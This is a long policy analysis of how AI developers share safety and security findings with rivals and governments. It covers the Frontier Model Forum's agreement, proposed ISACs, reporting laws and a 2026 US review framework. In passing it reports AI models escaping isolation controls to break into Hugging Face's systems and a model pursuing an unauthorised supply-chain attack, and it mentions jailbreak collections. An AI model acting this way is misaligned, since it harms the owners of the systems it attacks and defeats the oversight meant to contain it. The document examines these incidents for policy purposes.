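| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

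Most participants only received information. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports that only 2 of the 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did so in 2018. This looks like free-riding. A participant receives the same indicators whether or not it contributes, and contributing takes staff time and carries some risk.

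Besides selfishness, a lack of staff and technology often kept small agencies and companies from contributing, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). They could email a written report, but converting it into the format AIS required was hard. AIS's broad membership also kept information out, because some federal agencies were willing to share with American companies but not with foreign members.

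With so few contributors, the total depended on one or two of them. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, and the annual volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. It was passing on data from its many customers, so the concentration is a little less extreme than it looks, but CISA would still lose most of its supply if the company left.

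The quality of the indicators was often poor. When the inspector general's staff asked 17 participants about quality for the 2020 audit, 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Five called the programme effective or helpful. In the next audit, participants complained about false alarms, some of them about harmless addresses. CISA responded with a list of known safe items and the scores that now accompany each indicator.

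CISA had also assigned few staff to the programme. In 2017 and 2018 nobody worked on it full time, and its manager went from spending half her time on it to a fifth. Some of the failure may therefore be due to neglect rather than the idea of sharing. In 2025 the service cost about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants, though other organisations receive the indicators second-hand.

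There is little evidence that AIS helps. For the 2025 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies. Those 10 found AIS useful, but people who care about a service are more likely to answer questions about it. The auditors also counted participants and indicators, but they did not compare break-ins at participating organisations with break-ins at similar organisations outside AIS, so their reports cannot show how many attacks it prevented.

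The response to the SolarWinds attack is one example of successful sharing. Attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many government agencies used. Organisations shared details of the code, so CISA and a military cyber unit could analyse its variants and trace where they came from.

Classifying warnings made them more expensive to share. In 2023 CISA gave 2,315 classified indicators to a few companies that run essential services. In 2024 it gave none, because it had concluded that the likely successes didn't justify the technology and staff costs. AI developers could run into the same problem, since they would want strict handling for their most sensitive findings.

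A supporter of an ISAC for AI can reasonably answer that AIS is a poor test. It sends millions of short technical entries to organisations with little in common, whereas a handful of AI developers could exchange a few detailed reports. In a group that small, the centre's staff would quickly notice a member that never contributed. They could also require members to contribute, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, but a member could meet that requirement with trivial warnings and keep the important ones to itself.

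### Where AI findings differ from software flaws

Coordinated disclosure works for software because the maker can repair a flaw and send the repair to users before the flaw is published, which reduces the harm of publishing it. An insight into how to build a stronger model can't be repaired or taken back, and a training method is just as useful to a careless developer after a 90-day delay. Often there is also no single maker to tell. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers had borrowed too readily from debates over software flaws, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. Someone who uses AI to write convincing lies exploits human trust, and a software update can't fix that.

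Even a clear weakness in a model can be hard to remove. In the hypothetical case, a filter might catch the pattern the company found but miss a slightly different one. Retraining the model might take longer than the disclosure period. If people have already downloaded the model, its maker cannot change their copies. A finder who then published on schedule would give attackers a method that still worked.

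Defenders of the analogy reply that software is not so different in practice. Many people never install updates, so old flaws remain usable for years after developers fix them. Security researchers respond by publishing a warning without a working attack, or by giving the developer more time. A delay can also help when no complete fix exists. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that withholding a result may make a real difference if people use the time to build defences.

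This reply works for weaknesses and attacks, but not for insights that make models more capable. The most defensible version of the proposal would therefore share only warnings about what went wrong, how to test for it and how serious it was. In the earlier example of the false test reports, the company would keep its training method to itself, and rivals would have to find their own fix.

Recipients may also profit from what they learn. A bank gains no customers from knowing which addresses a criminal uses, but an AI company might learn from a warning what a competitor is building, which approaches have failed, or which product to attack in its advertising. The Traffic Light Protocol does not prevent this, because its labels restrict whom recipients may tell, not how they may use the information. An engineer who reads a TLP:RED report about a failed experiment can obey the label and still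 save her company the cost of repeating the experiment.

Companies could deal with this through a contract that lets recipients use a warning only for safety and security. Such a contract would be hard to enforce, since a recipient cannot forget what it has read, and there would rarely be proof of why it had dropped a line of research. Leaving commercially valuable details out of the report would protect companies better, though it may also remove background that recipients need to act on the warning. Competitors in the security industry do share, even those that sell threat information. They presumably accept that rivals will gain something because they expect to gain as much in return. A leading AI developer may not expect this if it usually discovers problems first.

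Finally, computers can handle many security warnings without human help, because an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file looks the same to everyone. AI findings have no standard form, so two companies may use different words for the same failure, or test for it in ways that give different results. Standards would take a long time to develop. DHS began work on the formats that AIS uses in 2012, and CISA introduced the current versions ten years later. In 2025, CISA officials still complained that many security products did not support them properly.

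A small group of developers may not need a standard at first. If its members exchange only a few warnings a month, their engineers can read them and call one another with questions. A written report can also explain why something is dangerous, which AIS participants often could not tell from the indicators they received. The lack of a standard becomes a serious problem when the group wants to warn the thousands of smaller companies that build products on the developers' models, because most of those companies have nobody whose job is to read such reports.

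## What AI companies share with one another

Competing AI developers exchange some sensitive findings, mainly about attacks on their models and dangerous things the models can do. Most of what outsiders know comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum has published an outline of its members' sharing agreement but few details of how they use it, so it is clearer what the companies are allowed to share than how much they actually share.

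### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All the Frontier Model Forum's members signed the agreement in March 2025. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent a year with the members' experts and lawyers deciding what the agreement should cover. They had also tried some smaller exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several ways of getting past a model's safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

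The agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that make a model less safe or secure, or stop it working as intended | Jailbreaks (inputs that get past safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission | Who the attackers may be, how they attack, technical signs of an attack |
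| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

Unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, the agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company may use what it learns to test its models, strengthen its safeguards or prepare for incidents. It may also create training data to fix a known safety problem. This last permission could be hard to police. In the earlier example of the false test reports, a rival that trained its model to stop making them would fix a safety problem and also get a stronger model.

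The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared information in all three categories, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as some questions about biology. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

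Outsiders can't check any of this, because the Forum has not published the text of the agreement, the number of reports, or any penalty for breaking the rules. It also has not described any improvement in enough detail for anyone to judge it. An inspector general counted contributions to the US government's indicator service and found that most participants had contributed nothing. Without a similar count for the Forum, outsiders can't tell whether one company supplies nearly everything while the other five only read it.

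Many developers are also outside the six-member group, including xAI, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection in the United States, and DeepSeek in China. If Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that also works on xAI's model, the agreement gives it no way to warn xAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers but has not named them. They seem unlikely to include a Chinese company, since some members are using the Forum to protect themselves against Chinese competitors.

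### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates information sharing from two other activities that people often confuse with it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, preferably before anything goes wrong | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
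| Parties | Companies, researchers and governments | The company and a regulator or oversight body | The company's own teams and those affected, sometimes with outside specialists |

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Stopping the models and repairing the damage was incident response. Notifying a government body would be incident reporting. Telling Anthropic and Google which controls had failed, so that they could check their own, would be information sharing.

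It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave its rivals such a warning. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers later disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The companies may have told one another sooner than they told the public. If they did not, the agreement failed in the kind of case it was written for, since it lists autonomous action as an example of a dangerous capability.

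The Forum wants governments to keep sharing between companies separate from official reporting. A company may decide not to warn its rivals about a near miss if doing so means it must file an official report. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they benefit from narrow reporting rules. But the worry is reasonable, and companies already hesitate to share security warnings for similar legal reasons.

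### The exchange about copied models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models by distillation. They wanted to detect Chinese companies that did this in breach of their terms of service.

This is an easy case for cooperation. A cheap copy of any leading model competes with all three companies, so each benefits when another catches the copier. The companies could describe suspicious accounts and patterns of use to one another without revealing how they build their models.

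The companies in the April exchange had both commercial and safety reasons to cooperate, so the exchange fits the idea that AI companies share most readily where their commercial interests agree, but can't establish it. Meserole told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. The other things that members share can't establish the idea either. A company that warns others about a jailbreak makes rival models safer and gives up almost nothing, so it would send the warning even if it cared only about its own interests.

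A better test would be a finding that helps rivals and puts the sender at a disadvantage, such as a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. The "safety protocols" in the Forum's progress update might include such a finding, but the update doesn't describe them. Until a clear example emerges, the commercial explanation seems more likely, because the companies are known to have shared only what they lose little by giving away.

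### How antitrust law limits sharing

Even companies that want to share more have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself. But competitors who know one another's prices, launch dates or research plans can more easily stop competing, and a court may treat the exchange as evidence that they agreed to do so.

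A safety warning can easily include commercially sensitive information. Suppose a company tells a rival that its new model can help design a pathogen, and describes the test that revealed this. The rival can run the same test, and neither company has learned much about the other's business. If the first company adds that it will delay the model by three months, it has disclosed a launch date. If the two then agree to wait, they have restricted competition, even though the delay might benefit everyone else. American courts usually weigh the harm from such an agreement against its benefits, so the companies' lawyers can't be sure how a judge would rule.

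The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes this risk for warnings about attacks on computer systems, but it may not cover findings about how a model behaves. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Forum says its legal arrangements keep the exchange within antitrust law. Those arrangements may also explain why the agreement covers so little, though the Forum says it is narrow in order to bring together the engineers who work on a particular problem and spare them reports they can't use.

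### Plans for a wider exchange

The US government's proposed AI-ISAC would reach many more organisations than the Forum does. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed three government bodies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set it up. AI companies would exchange warnings through it and brief officials, who could then alert hospitals, banks and power companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

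At that point the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that departments were reviewing it, that several options remained open and that he had no completion date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes the same talks as an "ongoing policy dialogue". Andersen wanted to get the design right so that AI companies would not feel they had to create a parallel group later, though the largest developers already had one.

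Existing groups have not been eager for a new centre. The information technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC) titled its response to the plan *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole told Congress in June that improving existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation both run such channels, which gives them a reason to prefer them, but a new centre would still have to earn its members' trust from scratch.

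The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened, and the government has since turned to other projects. In July it announced Gold Eagle, which deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not with flaws in AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). By September it had scaled Gold Eagle back to sorting reports and removing duplicates, according to a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

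In November, Trump's AI task force was still discussing national standards for how developers should report safety incidents and share security information. CISA, which Andersen had represented in the talks about the AI-ISAC, was missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could struggle to work with the operators of essential services without CISA.

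MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a smaller scheme in October 2024. Organisations send it confidential accounts of incidents involving AI systems, and it removes identifying details before passing them on. MITRE considers organisations for membership when they submit an incident. This might discourage the free-riding that weakened the government's indicator service, although one submission is a small contribution to require for access.

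Any wide exchange would also need a common way to describe what went wrong. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed this. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants recommended common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents. They also said that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A company that receives a warning and sees nothing wrong with its own model therefore can't be sure the model is safe.

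### Safety research that stays inside companies

These schemes mostly deal with attacks, accidents and dangerous abilities. AI companies also research how to make models safe, but they keep some of that work inside the company. A 2025 post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, collects what current and former employees have said about this.

Accounts differ on how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, does get published. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential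 risk. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution.

The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The embargo is not specific to safety research, so it is only indirect evidence here. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy, though one said that not everything gets published and the other said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

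The post expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It suggests that ordinary reasons probably explain most of it: researchers are busy, a good paper takes a lot of work, and many useful improvements seem too small to be worth publishing. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish.

The author suspects that companies sometimes also withhold safety research for commercial reasons. A company might want customers to think of it as the only safe choice, or want a head start if governments tighten their rules. It might hide a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it. It might also keep quiet about a problem it can't solve.

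The evidence of hoarding is better for makers of self-driving cars. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the post discusses, interviewees said their companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But customers and regulators demand that self-driving cars be safe before they go on sale, so knowing how to prevent crashes is worth a lot of money. Safety research may be worth less to an AI company, which can sell its models without first proving they are safe.

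One commenter doubted that customers would reward a company for reducing existential risk, since that risk falls on everyone, whichever company they buy from. The author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic ones overlap. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks wastes money, and it may also be a sign of something much more dangerous. If the author is right, companies have a commercial reason to keep some of the most important research to themselves.

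The post originally urged readers to support the Forum. A commenter pointed out that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others exist mainly for publicity, and asked about the Forum's staff, budget and board. The author conceded the point and admitted relying mostly on the Forum's own writing, but still thought a body like the Forum could help researchers share work on existential risk with other AI companies. A company's lawyers and press officers might allow such sharing even if they would not allow publication, because a private exchange is less likely to cause bad publicity. The author did not endorse keeping such work from the public.

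Sharing privately with rivals seems plausible for research that would embarrass a company, such as evidence of a problem it can't solve. Rivals probably have the same problem, so they have little to gain from exposing it. Sharing works much less well for research that gives a company an advantage. The company would lose that advantage without earning the public credit that a paper would bring, so it would need something equally valuable in return.

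## The case for telling governments in confidence

A government doesn't sell a competing model, so a company gives up less by warning a government than by warning a rival. Unlike a company, a government can also order its own departments to repair their computers, help a small hospital protect itself, and prosecute people who exploit a flaw. Supporters of confidential notice therefore want developers to tell officials about dangerous findings before they become public.

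The head start matters most for cyberattacks. Suppose a developer discovers that its next model can break into software that thousands of hospitals use. If it announces this at release, hospitals and criminals find out on the same day. If it tells a government a month earlier, officials can press the software's maker to fix the flaw and get hospitals to install the fix before the announcement. The developer could contact the maker itself, as security researchers do. But if the model finds flaws in hundreds of products, one company can't easily warn everyone affected, and a hospital is more likely to act on a call from its own government than on an email from an AI company.

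Governments also have secret information that can help them judge how dangerous a finding is. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group lacks only one step of a process, and that an AI model can explain that step. A company that saw only the model's answer would not know that the answer mattered.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone build one needs to know which answers are dangerous, but American law keeps many of the details secret. Engineers without a security clearance may not be able to tell a textbook explanation from a missing piece of a weapon design.

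In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic put a version of its Claude model into a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous information out of it. After about a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see the list and used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

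Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and reported that it had sorted 96% of test conversations correctly. In a trial with a few hundred artificial prompts, it caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic found more false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations, partly because people were asking about nuclear matters in response to news from the Middle East.

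The exchange let each side keep its main secrets. The government learned what the model could do, and the company learned what to look for without learning how to build a bomb. But outsiders can't check the list or the tests behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objected in Wired that if the model had never seen sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would be little evidence of how thorough the NNSA's questions were.

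Nuclear weapons are also an unusually favourable case, because governments have held the relevant knowledge for eighty years and companies have almost none of it. When a model deceives its developer, the developer probably understands the problem better than any official. A government could still protect its own systems from such a model, but it would have less to teach the company in return.

### Agreements with the testing institutes

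Most confidential exchange between AI developers and governments takes place under voluntary agreements with two testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that these were not legally binding and gave the US institute access to models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its UK counterpart on safety feedback to the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for testing before release in May 2026, according to *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

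Developers sometimes give the institutes much more access than customers get. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had let AISI test unreleased safeguards and versions of its models that lacked the usual refusals. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, and it published an account only afterwards. Supporters of confidential sharing hope for results like this, though the account comes from OpenAI, which benefited from the arrangement.

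Governments can test models in confidence and still publish what they find. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models that they had tested before release. The AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal. In October 2026 it released an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). The institute could have hidden this embarrassing accident, so its decision to publish is some evidence that a government tester can keep a company's secrets and still report frankly.

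CAISI has gone the other way. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews. It had still not resumed publishing by November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had also lost two directors within months and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. A developer can tell such an office about a danger in confidence, but the office may have too few people to do much about it.

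Some findings still reach the public through CAISI's partners. In October the company Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and results for about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered most questions even when they recognised that the answer could serve harmful purposes. A Scale executive said governments also need some unpublished tests, because developers' models learn widely distributed ones and their scores then mean little. That justifies hiding the questions, but not the results or the rules for using them.

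### What the law requires

Some developers must report to governments even without an agreement. California's SB 53 (in effect since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models all set up confidential reporting.

| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
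| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
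| EU code | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code | A report on a model's risks and safeguards | The AI Office | Normally by the time the model goes on the EU market |

SB 53's internal-use summaries come closest to the sharing this view recommends. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and outsiders may not know it exists. The summaries give California some warning during that time, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to send them.

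Under the rules in California, New York and the EU, sensitive details stay private but the public still gets some information. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. New York's new office will also publish annual reports, and developers there may redact sensitive passages from the safety documents they have to publish. In the EU, the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Developers that follow the code publish summaries of their risk reports when others need them to assess or reduce a risk.

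The EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The code mainly adds deadlines, which range from two days for a serious disruption of essential services to fifteen days for some other harms.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 but injured nobody. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, OpenAI would have to report only if its models had used deception to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code fits this kind of case much more easily,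 because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to give the government a research finding. In the earlier example of the false test reports, the team could keep both the failure and the fix secret unless the failure counted as an incident or changed a risk assessment. A law requiring developers to report every dangerous idea would overwhelm officials with documents and be almost impossible to enforce, so governments will probably still learn of such ideas mainly when companies choose to share them.

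### The American framework of 2026

The federal government tried to arrange earlier warnings after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off signing a first executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. He signed another on 2 June. Lobbying had reportedly cut its review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

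*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can help choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before this first limited release, the public may wait longer.

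The order provides for confidentiality, protection of the developer's intellectual property and limits on how officials use a model. It promises developers less in return, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". But it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If that help arrives during the review, defenders can look for weaknesses in their own systems with a model that criminals do not yet have.

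The order says it creates no mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Harvard Law Review recounts that the department sent this order in a secret letter, without warning, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the dispute partly concerned a perceived flaw that would let adversaries get past a safeguard. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a wider release.

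The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI did not give that reason, and it might have agreed anyway. But confidential notice works only if companies are willing to report bad news, and a company that watched Anthropic lose its products over a suspected flaw has a reason to look less hard for flaws in its own model, or to understate them.

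Officials finished the framework by early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that they did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were, which displeased smaller developers.

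### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework, its participants, its terms and its legal basis. It sued them on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review and Congress would soon have to decide on related legal protections.

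In September the two sides narrowed the request to four kinds of record. On 30 October, twelve weeks after the original request, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, refused to release any of the 30 records, or 60 pages, that the agencies had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
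- A seven-page draft of an executive order, from May, includes discussion of legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages that told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government says it drew up the lists of partners from companies' confidential customer lists.

The government said that releasing classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies' warnings from public-records requests, and the government also used this exemption to withhold the rules of its own programme and the names of partners. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

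The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of the seven-page framework secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and foreign spies would want a list of every organisation with early access to a powerful hacking tool. But other parts could probably be released, since people briefed on the framework have already told reporters its main definition. Publishing the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the limits on official use would not reveal a weakness in any model.

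Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies and partners fairly. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders might not be able to detect it, because neither the companies nor the government has to publish review results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The public knows little more than that about any review.

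Defenders of confidentiality can answer that the public does not have to see everything. A judge can inspect disputed records in private, and members of Congress can question officials behind closed doors. This is a reasonable answer, and it may soon be tested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI policy. One of them is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents while overriding only weaker state laws. But these checks are slow. Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and the centre was still silent in November.

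The White House has meanwhile turned to companies' own controls. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September and agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced milestones do not include publishing the framework.

### When officials want to use the danger

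A report that explains how to make a model break into computers is a warning to defenders, but an intelligence agency could use it as a set of instructions. The June order lets the NSA decide which models are dangerously good at hacking, and the NSA itself breaks into foreign computers. That work gives it the expertise to judge the models well, but also a reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed.

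This has gone wrong before with ordinary software. The NSA reportedly knew for years about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. Hackers published the NSA's method for exploiting the flaw in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. If the NSA had told Microsoft as soon as it found the flaw, far fewer computers would probably have been vulnerable.

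The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that officials discover, and it published the rules in 2017. Officials from several departments weigh a flaw's value for spying against the risk to the product's users. It is unclear whether this procedure would cover a method of making an AI model attack computers. A developer could also set terms when it shares a finding, and the June order allows for limits on use. But the terms that matter are in the withheld framework, and a company would struggle to find out if an intelligence agency broke them.

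The administration has also shown that it dislikes such limits. On 5 June it directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology, which some experts saw as a response to Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon. Contracts to supply a model are different from agreements to test one, but Anthropic, which had earlier helped the government with nuclear risks, could reasonably wonder whether a finding it shares for defence would stay with the people working on defence.

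A developer can reduce this risk by choosing what to send and to whom. The NNSA could do its part of the nuclear work without learning how Anthropic trains its models. An office that repairs hospital computers needs to know which software is vulnerable but does not need the prompts that made the model attack it. Limiting what is sent does not help when the government runs its own tests on the model, because the testers can discover the dangerous methods themselves.

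### The dispute over Britain's access

If one government learns of a danger first, its allies may have to wait. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK's AISI, although it had let similar American bodies test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, though it had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

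AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his claim that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in ability across the industry. So Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but these relationships had not been enough to get AISI the model. The committee also complained, in a letter that asked for a reply by 15 September, that AISI had offered to appear before it only during a recess, when members would be away.

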